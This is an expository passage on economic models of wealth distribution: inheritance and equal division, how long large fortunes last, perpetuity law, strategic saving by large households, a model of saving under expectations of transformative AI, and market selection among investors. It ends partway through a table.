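Wold and Whittle (1957), in *A Model Explaining the Pareto Distribution of Wealth*, asked what distribution of wealth results when fortunes grow steadily and owners' deaths break them up. In the version that Benhabib and Bisin (2018), in *Skewed Wealth Distributions*, present, every fortune grows at a rate g, a fraction d of owners die each year, and n heirs divide each estate equally. Wealth then has a Pareto tail whose exponent α solves

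$$\frac{g}{d}\,\alpha = n\left(1-n^{-\alpha}\right)$$

Suppose one owner in 30 dies each year and fortunes grow by 2.5% a year. With two heirs per owner, the Pareto exponent α is 2, so a quarter as many people own more than $2 billion as own more than $1 billion. With three heirs, α is about 4, and the fraction is about a fifteenth. With one heir, nothing offsets the growth of fortunes, so no stationary distribution exists.

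The model has no marriage, and two heirs per person would make the population grow by 3.3% a year. If we count couples instead, three children who marry people of equal wealth form one and a half new couples, so n is 1.5. Fortunes then need to grow by only 1.5% a year to produce an exponent of 1.5, which is roughly the actual exponent for the United States. Equal division can therefore limit the largest fortunes and still leave wealth very unequal. The model also needs to keep the poorest heirs' wealth from shrinking towards nothing, so Wold and Whittle impose a minimum.

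Joseph Stiglitz's 1969 model adds wages, which make equal division much more powerful. Suppose every family saves a fraction m of its income, wages are w per person, the return on capital is r and the population grows at a rate g. Capital per person, k, then changes by

$$\dot{k} = m(w+rk)-gk$$

When every family saves a share m of its income, capital earns a return r, and the population grows at rate g, a difference in wealth per person between two families changes at the rate mr − g. In a steady state, g is larger than mr because some saving comes out of wages, so the difference shrinks. If families save 10% of income, capital is worth five years' income and earns 36% of all income, and the population grows by 2% a year, the difference halves about every 54 years. If nobody saves out of wages, every family's capital grows at the same rate and inequality never shrinks.

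Menchik (1977), in *Primogeniture, Equal Sharing, and the U.S. Distribution of Wealth*, notes that under primogeniture the wealth distribution in Stiglitz's economy approaches a version of the Pareto distribution instead of equality. Younger children start with nothing, and the largest fortunes belong to the longest unbroken lines of eldest children. Stiglitz assumes, though, that all families save in the same way. If families differed permanently in patience, equal division would remove only the inequality that comes from different starting points.

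Blinder (1973), in *A Model of Inherited Wealth*, isolated the effect of marriage. Every couple has one son and one daughter, consumes all its income and passes on exactly what it inherited. The average couple's wealth never changes, so any equalisation comes from rich heirs marrying poorer ones. If the son receives a fraction a of the estate and p is the correlation between spouses' wealth, each generation multiplies inequality (the standard deviation of wealth divided by its mean) by

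$$\sqrt{a^2+(1-a)^2+2a(1-a)p}$$

| Correlation between spouses' wealth | Generations to halve inequality, equal shares | One child gets 80% | One child gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | never |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 5.0 | never |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 8.0 | never |
| 0.75 | 10.4 | 16.6 | never |
| 1 | never | never | never |

Blinder guessed that inequality in the United States would halve in about a century. If children inherit equal shares and generations last 30 years, this requires a correlation of about 0.3 between spouses' wealth. With a correlation of 0.75, halving would take three centuries.

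Mild favouritism toward one heir has little effect on income inequality in a 1973 simulation by Frederic Pryor that Menchik describes. In one set of runs, rich and poor couples had three children and middle-class couples had one. The Gini coefficient of income settled at 0.30 to 0.31 under primogeniture and at 0.13 to 0.17 under equal division. Giving one of three children half the estate and the others a quarter each produced almost the same result as equal division.

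Wealthy Americans seem to have divided their estates quite equally. Menchik examined 379 estates of people with at least two children who died in Connecticut, mostly in the 1930s and 1940s, leaving $40,000 or more. In families with one son and one daughter, the son received an average of 48.3%. In 62.5% of all two-child families the shares were identical, and parents with larger estates didn't favour sons more. Connecticut's death tax gave parents no reason to equalise shares, so the equal division probably reflects what they wanted.

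### How long large fortunes last

In a 2015 study, Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins used rare surnames to follow families through five generations, covering 18,869 people who died in England and Wales between 1858 and 2012. They estimated that 70% to 75% of a family's advantage or disadvantage in wealth, measured in logarithms, passes to the next generation. At the middle of that range, a family that starts with 100 times typical wealth has 28 times after one generation, 11 times after two and 2.5 times after five. Over the first 30 years, its relative wealth falls by about 4.2% a year.

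This is close to the dilution rate for three heirs, but the estimate also includes the effects of spending, taxes, poor returns and marriage, which can be just as large. A 40% estate tax once a generation is equivalent to losing 1.7% of the fortune a year. The top rate of British estate duty reached 80% in 1949, and a tax at that rate leaves an heir the same share as division among five. Yet Clark and Cummins found about the same persistence throughout the period, while taxes on large estates rose enormously. This suggests that estate taxes were not the main reason the average rich family's advantage shrank, though they may have mattered more for the few largest estates.

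Part of the recorded decline may also reflect concealment. *Hidden Wealth* (Cummins 2020) compares the wealth that surname dynasties declared at death with an estimate of what they should have owned, given wartime destruction, taxes and returns on capital. It concludes that the English elite hid roughly a fifth to a third of its wealth during much of the twentieth century.

Turnover on the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans greatly overstates how fast fortunes disappear. Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu reported in 2015 that only 34 names on the first list, from 1982, were still there in 2014, a loss of 7.4% of the names each year. But some people died and left large fortunes to heirs who each fell below the list's threshold. The threshold also rose from about $75 million to $1.55 billion, or 9.9% a year, so a fortune that grew by 8% a year could still drop off the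 list.

None of this evidence measures dilution separately. To do that, a study would have to compare the combined wealth of all of a founder's descendants with the wealth of each one.

### Laws that divide estates and laws that keep them whole

In 1793 the French revolutionary government required parents to divide nine-tenths of their property equally among their children. They could leave the other tenth as they wished, but not to one of the children. According to Daunton (2021), the law's aims included ending fathers' arbitrary power and the continuity of noble dynasties. In 1800 a new law raised the free portion to a quarter and let parents give it to one child. In a family with three children, the favoured child could then receive half the estate and the others a quarter each, the same division that made little difference in Pryor's simulation.

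English landowners, by contrast, used the law to keep estates whole. Under a strict settlement, usually signed when the eldest son married, the son agreed to receive only the income from the estate during his life and to pass the land intact to his own heir. Gobbi and Goñi (2018), in *Childless Aristocrats*, cite an estimate that about half the land in England was under such settlements in the mid-eighteenth century. Each generation had to sign a new settlement, and if the father died before the son's wedding, the heir was free to sell. The sixth Lord Craven died when his son was barely eighteen, so no settlement stopped the son from selling parts of the estate. Scottish landowners could bind their heirs forever with a perpetual entail.

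A settlement prevents an heir from spending or dividing the capital, so the survival of settled estates doesn't show how much division alone would have reduced them. Using records from 1650 to 1882, Gobbi and Goñi found that settlements also reduced childlessness among heirs by 14.7 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 17%. They argue that an heir who could not sell the estate had more reason to want children, because without them it would go to a distant relative.

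Childlessness is the main danger for a family that avoids splitting its fortune by having few heirs. If each owner has a 17% chance of dying childless, a fortune has a 39% chance of passing from parent to child five times in a row. At 2.4%, which Gobbi and Goñi give as the natural rate of childlessness, the chance is 89%.

Parliament weakened settlements with the Settled Land Act of 1882, which let the current holder sell the land but required the proceeds to pass to the next generation. English judges had already limited how far ahead an owner could control property through the rule against perpetuities, which the official notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* trace to the late seventeenth century. At common law, the rule required future interests in property to take effect within the lifetime of people already alive plus 21 years.

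### Thellusson's will

Settlements preserved an estate but let each holder consume its income, so the fortune didn't have to grow. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, designed a trust that would also reinvest the income. He left land that earned about £4,500 a year in rent, and more than £600,000 in other property. His sons received comparatively small legacies. The trustees had to reinvest the income until the death of the last of nine sons and grandsons, all of whom were alive or conceived when he died. The fortune would then go to the eldest male descendants of his sons.

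The courts upheld the will because it stayed within the perpetuity period. Parliament responded with the Accumulations Act of 1800, which in most cases limited the accumulation of income to 21 years after the owner's death. The Act didn't apply to Thellusson's will, so the trust continued until the last of the nine died in 1856.

At 5% a year, £600,000 would have grown to £10.7 million in those 59 years. The 1911 *Encyclopædia Britannica* gives an estimate of over £14 million for the whole estate. But the two descendants received little more than Thellusson had left when the House of Lords decided in 1859 that they should inherit. The *Britannica* attributes this to heavy legal expenses. Low returns probably contributed too, since the trustees bought land under the will between 1804 and 1818, according to English Heritage. If that land earned 3% a year, the £600,000 would have grown to £3.4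 million, so returns that low could account for much of the shortfall but not all.

Governments have since relaxed these limits. The *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* sets a perpetuity period of 125 years in England and Wales and lets most new private trusts accumulate income for that whole period. At a real return of 3%, a trust that paid out nothing would grow fortyfold over those 125 years. The Irish Law Reform Commission's *Rule against Perpetuities and Cognate Rules* (2000) recommended abolishing the rule because it often struck down reasonable family gifts and harmless commercial arrangements. Several American states have abolished it. Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated that these states had attracted about $100 billion in trust assets by 2003.

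A perpetual trust keeps the capital undivided, but its beneficiaries still divide the income. If each beneficiary has three children, this dilutes the income per beneficiary by 3.7% a year.

### Franklin's bequests to Boston and Philadelphia

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each in funds meant to run for 200 years. The cities had no heirs to provide for and paid no estate tax, so the funds show what can go wrong with a fortune even when it is neither divided among heirs nor taxed at death.

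Franklin wanted the cities to lend the money at 5% to young married tradesmen who had completed an apprenticeship. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. The cities would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend the remaining £31,000 for another century, until it grew to £4,061,000. At the exchange rate of Franklin's time, that is about $18 million for each city.

Boston's fund grew by 4.6% a year instead of the planned 5%, so after the first century it held about $391,000, two thirds of the planned amount. By 1990 Boston had between $4.5 million and $5 million, about a quarter of the plan, and Philadelphia had about $2 million, a ninth of the plan. Some borrowers didn't repay. As factories replaced apprenticeships, fewer people qualified for loans, and the managers moved money into safe investments with lower returns. Over a century, a fund that earns 4% a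 year ends up with only 38% as much as one that earns 5%.

Even at Franklin's full 5%, the cities' share of the country's wealth would not have grown. Output in the United States, in current dollars, grew by roughly 5.3% a year between 1790 and 1990. A fund that earned 5% throughout and paid nothing out would have grown 17,000-fold but shrunk by almost half relative to the economy.

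## Large savers who hold back to keep returns up

Franklin's two funds were far too small to affect the interest rate, but a household that owned all the capital in an economy would almost certainly affect it. The Ramsey argument assumes that even this household is a price-taker. Sorger (2002), in *On the long-run distribution of capital in the Ramsey model*, objected that this assumption conflicts with the argument's conclusion. If a few patient households own everything, they will notice that their own saving lowers the return. They may then save less, which leaves room for others to own capital.

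The objection is weak if millions of households are tied as the most patient. Pichler and Sorger (2006), in *Markov Perfect Equilibria in the Ramsey Model*, consider it most relevant to economies with a few large players, such as countries that trade with each other or ethnic and regional groups that act as one.

### The saving rule for a large household

Suppose there are N households, each with one unit of labour, and each knows how the interest rate r depends on the total capital stock K. A household that saves one more unit earns r on it. The extra unit also lowers the interest rate by some amount d, so a household that owns capital k loses d × k in interest. But extra capital raises wages too. With constant returns to scale, where doubling both inputs doubles output, workers as a group gain exactly what owners of existing capital lose. Each household's wage therefore rises by d × K/N.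 In a steady state, a household i that owns capital satisfies

$$\rho_i = r - d\left(k_i-\frac{K}{N}\right)$$

A household with more capital than average loses more interest than it gains in wages, so it stops saving while r is still above its discount rate ρ. A household with less than average gains on balance, and wants to keep some capital even though r is below its discount rate. (A progressive income tax also makes saving less rewarding for the rich, and Sorger shows that it too can leave every household with capital.)

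If every household owns something, the terms in brackets sum to zero across households. The interest rate r then equals the average discount rate, so the gross return 1 + r equals the average of 1/β. If households took the interest rate as given, r would equal the lowest discount rate instead.

In the two-household example, the discount rates are 6.38% and 9.89%, so the interest rate is their average, 8.14%. Adding 5% for depreciation gives a marginal product of 13.14%, which requires 4.83 units of capital per worker, or 9.66 in total. With this production function, 1% more capital lowers the marginal product by 0.64%, so one extra unit lowers the interest rate by 0.87 percentage points. Under the saving rule, the patient household owns (8.14 − 6.38)/0.87, or 2.02, units more than the average of 4.83. It therefore owns 6.85 units, and the impatient household owns 2.82.

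At these holdings, one more unit of saving costs the patient household 0.060 in interest on its other capital and adds 0.042 to its wage. The net loss lowers its return on that unit from 8.14% to 6.38%, which equals its discount rate. The impatient household would lose only 0.025 in interest and gain the same 0.042 in wages, so one more unit of saving would effectively earn it 9.89%.

The impatient household now consumes 1.36 a year, compared with 1.22 under price-taking, even though having less capital in the economy lowers its wage from 1.22 to 1.13. The patient household consumes 1.69 in the steady state instead of 1.99, but it consumes more before then because it builds up less capital.

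The result depends on whether savers consider their effect on wages. In Sorger's 2002 model, households know that they affect the interest rate but take wages as given. Everyone who owns capital then has a reason to hold back, including those with less than average. In the two-household example, this model gives holdings of 3.40 and 1.89 and an interest rate of 14.3%. The rest of this section uses the version in which households also consider their effect on wages, from Sorger's 2008 paper *Strategic saving decisions in the infinite-horizon model*.

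When households consider their effect on wages as well as on returns, market power matters only if they differ. Pichler and Sorger prove that identical households end up with the same capital as price-takers, because nobody owns more than the average. Özer and Sağlam (2016), in *Strategic Interaction and Catching Up*, study households that are equally patient but start with different amounts of wealth. These differences would last forever among price-takers, but large savers end up equally rich because the richer ones hold back and the poorer ones save more.

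Their equations also show how quickly this effect fades as the number of households grows. With a β of 0.94, logarithmic utility and the production function used here, a small difference in wealth takes about 10 years to halve with two households, 31 years with ten, about 240 with a hundred and about 2,300 with a thousand.

### When savers respond to each other

The calculation above assumes that each household chooses a plan for all future years and takes the other's plan as fixed. Economists call the outcome an open-loop equilibrium. Its weakness is that neither household revises its plan, so if the patient one unexpectedly built up more capital, the impatient one would carry on as before, even if that was no longer its best choice.

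Pichler and Sorger let each household's saving depend on what both households currently own. In the resulting Markov perfect equilibrium, each household knows how the other will react. They had to solve for the equilibrium numerically, and the two-household example uses numbers from their main case.

| How households save | Interest rate | Patient household's capital | Impatient household's capital | Patient household's share |
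|---|---|---|---|---|
| As price-takers | 6.4% | 12.09 | 0 | 100% |
| By fixed plans | 8.1% | 6.85 | 2.82 | 71% |
| In response to each other | 8.1% | 7.16 | 2.58 | 74% |

The patient household owns slightly more when the two households respond to each other than when each treats the other's plan as fixed. We can see why by putting Pichler and Sorger's holdings back into their saving conditions, which imply that each household cuts its capital when the other adds some. If the patient household saves more, the impatient one sells a little, so the interest rate falls by less than it would if the impatient household's plan were fixed. This weakens the patient household's reason to hold back by about 14%. The impatient household wants capital because it raises its wage. But when it saves more, the patient household cuts back, so the wage rises less. This weakens the impatient household's extra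 reason to save by about 8%.

These reactions depend on the households' utility functions, which don't affect the steady state under price-taking or fixed plans. An impatient household that strongly dislikes uneven consumption saves most of a temporary rise in its wage, so it may add capital when the patient household does. In the most extreme case Pichler and Sorger report, the patient household owns 6.74 units of capital and the impatient one 2.84, a slightly more equal split than under fixed plans. In all their examples, though, the more patient household owns more.

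Large savers also make the total capital stock less sensitive to differences in patience. If both households have a β of 0.925, the economy accumulates 9.7 units of capital. If one has 0.95 and the other 0.90, price-takers accumulate 14.2 units, while large savers accumulate between 9.6 and 9.8, whether they follow fixed plans or respond to each other.

In every computed case, the economy settles at the steady state, but an impatient household can run out of capital along the way. In one example, a patient household with a discount factor of 0.95 starts with 15.5 units of capital, and an impatient one with a discount factor of 0.90 starts with 1 unit. Both have more than they want in the long run, so both sell, and the impatient household runs out. The patient household keeps selling, which raises the interest rate until the impatient one starts to save again. In Mitra and Sorger's model,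 it would never do so.

### How many rivals the mechanism survives

Robert Becker and Ciprian Foias, who studied the dynamics of Sorger's model in 2007, also considered only two households. We can use Sorger's condition to calculate what happens with more. For the next table, we copy both households in the example, each with one unit of labour, and assume fixed plans.

| Households of each type | Interest rate | Impatient households' share of capital | Capital per worker |
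|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1% | 29% | 4.83 |
| 2 | 8.1% | 8% | 4.83 |
| 3 | 7.7% | 0% | 5.07 |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0% | 5.74 |
| 100 | 6.4% | 0% | 6.01 |
| Price-takers | 6.4% | 0% | 6.04 |

Impatient households keep about 8% of the capital when there are two households of each type, and none when there are three. With three, each patient household owns a third of the capital and has a sixth of the labour, so it still holds back its saving a little, and the interest rate is above the patient households' discount rate. But the rate is too low to make impatient households save, even counting the rise in their wages. With ten of each type, the capital stock is within 5% of its level under price-taking.

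The mechanism works with more competing households when the gap in patience is smaller. With discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95, the less patient households own some capital as long as there are at most five households of each type. With 0.96 and 0.959, the limit is 54 of each type.

The number of patient savers matters most. In the earlier economy with one patient household and 99 impatient ones, the patient household owns only 38% of the capital under fixed plans, instead of all of it, and the interest rate is about 9.9%. With two patient households and a very large number of impatient ones, the two together own 74%. Three patient households are enough to leave the impatient with nothing, however many impatient households there are.

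The assumption of fixed plans is hard to defend for the single patient household. Each of the 99 others is nearly a price-taker and wants to sell whenever the interest rate is below about 9.9%. Buying their capital hardly changes total capital or the interest rate, so the patient household has little reason to stop. A household that understood this might well keep buying until it owned everything, and only then hold back, much as a monopolist keeps its price just low enough to deter new competitors. Capital would then be about a third below its level under price-taking, and wages 14% lower. This is a conjecture, because Pichler and Sorger solved their model only for two households. If it's right, a large saver who anticipates others' reactions still ends up with all the capital, and its restraint mainly harms workers.

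### Collusion

Patient households could restore their market power by acting together. Suppose there are three households of each type, and the three patient ones agree to save as a single household would, while the impatient ones still decide separately. Under fixed plans, the interest rate rises from 7.7% to 9.0%, the impatient households' share of capital rises from zero to 21%, and wages fall by 5%.

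Such an agreement would be hard to keep. Each member bears only part of the loss when the interest rate falls, so at the agreed holdings one more unit of saving still earns that member about 8.1%, well above its discount rate of 6.4%. Each member would therefore want to save more than it had promised, and could do so through assets the others don't see. Patience would make the agreement easier to keep, because a patient member cares more about the higher returns it would lose if the agreement collapsed.

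Özer and Sağlam defend models with few players partly by arguing that members of the same economic class tend to save in similar ways. But a million patient households that save identically have no market power if they decide separately, because each will ignore the effect of its own saving on the interest rate. To gain market power, they would need a common decision-maker, such as a government, a family council or a trust that invests for all of them.

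### If returns barely fall as capital grows

All these results depend on how steeply returns fall. In the two-household example, 1% more capital lowers its marginal product by 0.64%, and the impatient household owns 29% of the capital. If the decline were only 0.4%, with the marginal product still at 13.14%, that household would own 17%. At 0.3% it would own 5.5%, and below 0.27% it would own nothing. If the return didn't fall at all, even a household that owned all the capital would have no reason to hold back.

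Returns fall in the standard model because each additional machine has fewer workers to operate it. They fall less if machines can replace workers. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which capital and labour may be complements at any given level of automation, but more tasks become automated as data and capital accumulate, until almost no labour is needed. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) cites work by Trammell and Korinek showing that, with enough automation, machines can in effect reproduce themselves. A shortage of workers would then no longer reduce the return on additional capital, and large savers would lose their main reason to hold back.

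### A race to own future labour

Large savers may even have a reason to save *more* than price-takers, if wealth today determines who receives some later prize. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, builds a model in which the prize is AI labour. At an unknown date, AI replaces all human workers, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The total amount of labour stays the same, but AI systems now supply it, and households receive the wages of these systems in permanent shares that depend on their capital at that moment. Household i's share is proportional to

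$$\left(\frac{k_i}{K}\right)^{\lambda}$$

where λ measures how much wealth matters. If λ is 0, everyone gets the same amount of AI labour. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more, and if λ is higher, the richest get a disproportionate share.

Capital is now worth more than the income it earns. Maresca assumes logarithmic utility and a β of 0.99, so a household values 1% more AI labour forever at about a full year's consumption. Before anyone expects AI, 1% more capital costs about a tenth of a year's consumption. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving next year, a rough calculation suggests that the prospect of more AI labour adds about ten percentage points to the initial return on saving.

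Maresca takes the probabilities of AI's arrival from forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting platform Metaculus. The table gives interest rates in the first year, before AI has arrived.

| How much wealth matters (λ) | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
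| 2 | 10.5% | 17.7% | 12.9% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.4% |

With a λ of 1, households initially save about 80% of output, which Maresca concedes is extreme. Without the race, they would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be much richer later. All households are identical, so they all save more and nobody gains a larger share. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all agreed to save less.

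The race doesn't depend on market power, since Maresca's model has infinitely many households that each take prices as given. The incentive to hold back, by contrast, disappears once there are enough savers. With only a few savers, the race would be weakest for the largest. For two savers and a λ of 1, the formula implies that a saver who adds 1% to its capital increases its share of AI labour by 0.5% if it owns half the capital, but by only 0.01% if it owns 99%.

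The main objection is that these results follow from the rule for allotting AI labour, which Maresca assumes without modelling the market or political process behind it. When λ is 0, the one-year rate stays near 3%. The rule also assumes a fixed supply of AI labour. If firms could build more, households could buy it at its market price like any other machine, and being rich when AI arrived would bring no extra advantage.

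A commenter on *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI expectations*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper, argues that high saving need not be self-defeating, because savings pay for data centres, which may bring AI sooner. Maresca replied that the criticism was reasonable and that both mechanisms probably operate.

Interest rates are high because only capital counts towards a household's share. Anyone who lends money gives up a claim on AI labour, and so demands high interest in return. The return on capital itself falls as households save. If bonds counted in the same way, the two returns would be equal and interest rates would no longer be high, but the incentive to save would remain.

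Maresca's households are equally patient, so the model doesn't directly show who would end up owning the capital. But its rule would give impatient households a strong reason to own some before AI arrives. If λ is above zero, a household without capital when AI arrives receives no AI labour and has nothing to live on afterwards. With logarithmic utility, no household would accept that risk.

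## Patience against accuracy of belief in financial markets

So far, agents have shared correct beliefs about how likely future events are. Investors who disagree bet against each other, for instance by buying and selling shares, and those with worse forecasts tend to lose. A patient investor can lose more through bad bets than they gain by saving more.

### The market selection hypothesis

Economists first used the idea of market selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms survive if they make a profit, whatever their reasoning, and that they need only do better than their actual rivals. Milton Friedman added in 1953 that firms that act as if they maximise profits acquire resources and expand, while others shrink. In 1964 Paul Cootner applied the argument to investors, reasoning that those who forecast better than average grow richer,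 so their forecasts gain influence over prices.

In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) use the term "market selection hypothesis" for the idea that, among investors, markets shift wealth to those with correct beliefs.

Formal proofs came much later. Blume and Easley (1992) showed that among traders who all save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with all the wealth. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, points out that if nobody invests this way, the winner may not be the best forecaster. Sandroni let traders choose how much to save, and found that if markets are complete and some traders have correct beliefs, only they survive among the equally patient. A trader survives if its share of consumption does not go to zero. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why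 Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to all complete-market economies in which total output stays within fixed bounds. In these economies, survival depends only on discount factors and beliefs.

### The survival index

To see how patience and accuracy trade off, suppose someone tosses a coin every year, and traders can buy claims that pay one unit after heads and claims that pay one unit after tails. The true probability of heads is p, but a trader believes it is q. With logarithmic utility, the trader again consumes a fraction 1 − β of its wealth. It puts a share q of the rest into heads claims and 1 − q into tails claims.

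If a heads claim costs h, a trader with wealth w has βqw/h after heads. All traders pay the same price, so h cancels when we divide one trader's wealth by another's. After heads, the ratio of their wealth is multiplied by

$$\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}\times\frac{q_1}{q_2}$$

and after tails by the same expression with 1 − q in place of q. Averaging the logarithm over many tosses gives the long-run growth rate of the ratio, which is the difference between the two traders' *survival indices*:

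$$s = \ln\beta - \left[p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

The term in brackets is the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs, a measure of their average error. It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. The trader with the highest index ends up with all the wealth and consumption.

The next table compares two traders when the coin is fair. One has a β of 0.95 and knows the coin is fair, and the other has a β of 0.96 but may overestimate the chance of heads.

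| Patient trader's belief in heads | Yearly cost of its error | Its yearly gain on the accurate trader | Its relative wealth typically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.05% | doubles in 66 years |
| 55% | 0.50% | 0.54% | doubles in 127 years |
| 57% | 0.99% | 0.06% | doubles in 1,200 years |
| 57.2% | 1.05% | 0 | has no trend |
| 60% | 2.04% | −0.99% | halves in 70 years |
| 70% | 8.72% | −7.67% | halves in 9 years |

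The patient trader loses its lead if it believes the chance of heads is above about 57.2%. This threshold rises to 62.5% with discount factors of 0.94 and 0.91, and falls to 52.3% with 0.96 and 0.959.

The trade-off also depends on how often traders bet. If the coin is tossed every month instead of every year, errors cost traders twelve times as much a year, while the advantage of being more patient stays the same. The break-even belief for the traders in the table falls from 57.2% to 52.1%, and with daily tosses it falls to 50.4%. Patience therefore matters much less among people who often trade on their opinions than among people who rarely do.

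Prices in this economy are an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by the wealth they invest. If the patient trader ends up with all the wealth while believing that heads has a 57% chance, claims on heads are permanently more expensive than claims on tails, although the coin is fair. QuantEcon's online lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, which derives the index, gives a case in which a trader with better beliefs loses everything if its discount factor is less than 0.81 times its rival's.

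The result does not depend on logarithmic utility. In complete markets, each trader buys more consumption in the futures it thinks likely, so after t years and a given series of events, two traders' marginal utilities satisfy

$$\frac{u_1'(c_1)}{u_2'(c_2)} = \text{constant}\times\frac{\beta_2^t\,P_2}{\beta_1^t\,P_1}$$

where P is the probability a trader originally gave to that series. If trader 1 has the lower index, the right side grows without limit. Total consumption is bounded, so trader 2's marginal utility can't fall to zero. Trader 1's marginal utility must therefore go to infinity, which means its consumption goes to zero.

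### Learning and ties

The traders in the table have fixed beliefs. A trader who starts with several theories, including the correct one, and updates by Bayes' rule makes smaller and smaller errors, so in the long run its index is just ln β. Among traders who all learn the truth this way, the most patient still ends up with all the wealth.

Blume and Easley show that, among equally patient traders, those who must estimate more unknown quantities learn more slowly and eventually lose everything to those who estimate fewer. But this happens very slowly. If one trader estimates one more quantity than another, its relative wealth is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. With one observation a year, it halves between year 100 and year 400. Over the same period, a discount factor of 0.96 instead of 0.95 raises a trader's relative wealth 23-fold.

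If two traders have the same index but different beliefs, neither dominates permanently. For example, two equally patient traders might put the chance of heads on a fair coin at 45% and 55%. Each trader's share of wealth keeps swinging between nearly zero and nearly 100%, and at almost any given date one of them owns nearly everything. In a similar case that QuantEcon simulated, one of the two had more than 95% of consumption after 2,000 periods in 96% of simulations.

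### The Kelly rule

In 1956 John Kelly asked how a gambler should bet to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. The answer, known as the Kelly rule, is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by some factor, so after many bets, growth depends on the average logarithm of these factors. If traders can buy claims on every outcome, the rule is to invest in each outcome in proportion to its probability. A trader with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs follows this rule.

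Other traders may prefer a different strategy even if they know the odds. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a casino pays even money. The table shows what traders bet on heads if their marginal utility is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is their consumption and a higher γ means more risk aversion.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Share of wealth bet | Expected growth of wealth per toss | Long-run growth per toss |
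|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1 (Kelly rule) | 20% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 7.7% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 100% | 20% | certain ruin |

None of these traders is making a mistake. The trader with a γ of 0.5 accepts almost no typical growth in exchange for a small chance of an enormous fortune. But a trader who follows the Kelly rule, even out of habit and without understanding probability, will eventually be far richer than all the others. Blume and Easley (2007) note in *Market Competition and Selection* that utility-maximising traders can lose everything to traders whose behaviour no rational preferences would explain, even if both save at the same rate.

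This is consistent with their theorem that only patience and beliefs matter, because in the theorem traders also choose how much to save, and the odds can change. If total output is constant, prices approach the true probabilities as accurate traders gain wealth. At fair odds, a risk-averse trader with correct beliefs has no reason to bet, so the differences between the rows of the table disappear.

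The gap between expected and typical growth also matters for a well-known argument that mistaken traders survive. In 1991 Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued that overconfident traders take more risk and so earn higher returns on average. Most of them would do badly, but a lucky few would grow rich enough to raise the group's share of wealth. Blume and Easley reply that this argument holds only with infinitely many traders. In any finite group, every overconfident trader's share eventually goes to zero, so the group's share does too. With millions of traders, though, this may take a very long time.

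### Growth and the speed of selection

The theorem also requires that total output stays within fixed bounds. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studies an economy that grows, and finds that risk aversion then affects survival as well. If output grows at an average rate g and marginal utility is again proportional to c^(−γ), the index becomes

$$s = \ln\beta - \text{error of belief} - \gamma g$$

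A trader with a high γ gets little extra utility from consumption in a richer future, so saves less today. Blume and Easley point out that calling this an effect of risk aversion is misleading, because it would occur even if the future were certain. The effect comes from the trader's dislike of uneven consumption over time, and in this model γ measures both that dislike and risk aversion.

In a growing economy, the effect can easily outweigh a difference in patience, so the agent with the lowest discount rate does not always end up with all the wealth. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year and two traders both have correct beliefs. A trader with a β of 0.96 and a γ of 2 has an index of −0.081. A trader with a β of 0.95 and a γ of 1 has a higher index, −0.071, so it ends up with all the wealth despite being less patient. This would still happen if the less patient trader believed that a fair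 coin lands heads 56% of the time.

In Yan's model, investors with wrong beliefs lose out when all investors have the same preferences, but the calibrations show that this process is "excessively slow". QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* gives an example in which growth varies randomly and one of two investors, who start out equal, overestimates average growth by a tenth of a standard deviation. If growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a year, this is an error of 0.2 points. The mistaken investor still has a 24% chance of being ahead after 200 years and a 6% chance after 1,000 years.

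In the same example, an error of about 0.3 percentage points in an investor's estimate of average growth would cancel the advantage of a β of 0.96 over 0.95. After a century of data, the average growth rate is still uncertain by about 0.4 points in either direction, so a patient investor could keep a mistaken view of growth for generations without clear evidence against it.

### When optimists save more

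*Recursive preferences* use separate numbers for aversion to risk and aversion to uneven consumption over time. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) shows that with such preferences, under many plausible assumptions, investors with mistaken beliefs can survive alongside accurate ones or end up with all the wealth.

Suppose optimists overestimate average growth by half a percentage point a year, and growth again has a standard deviation of 2 points. All investors have a risk aversion of 5 and an *elasticity of intertemporal substitution* of 1.5. This elasticity measures how readily people postpone consumption when returns rise. Investors with an elasticity above 1 save more when they expect a higher return. An investor survives if their wealth grows faster than everyone else's when they own almost nothing. The table shows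 the results for both cases, calculated with QuantEcon's version of Borovička's formulas.

| Effect on wealth growth, in percentage points a year | A tiny optimist among accurate investors | A tiny accurate investor among optimists |
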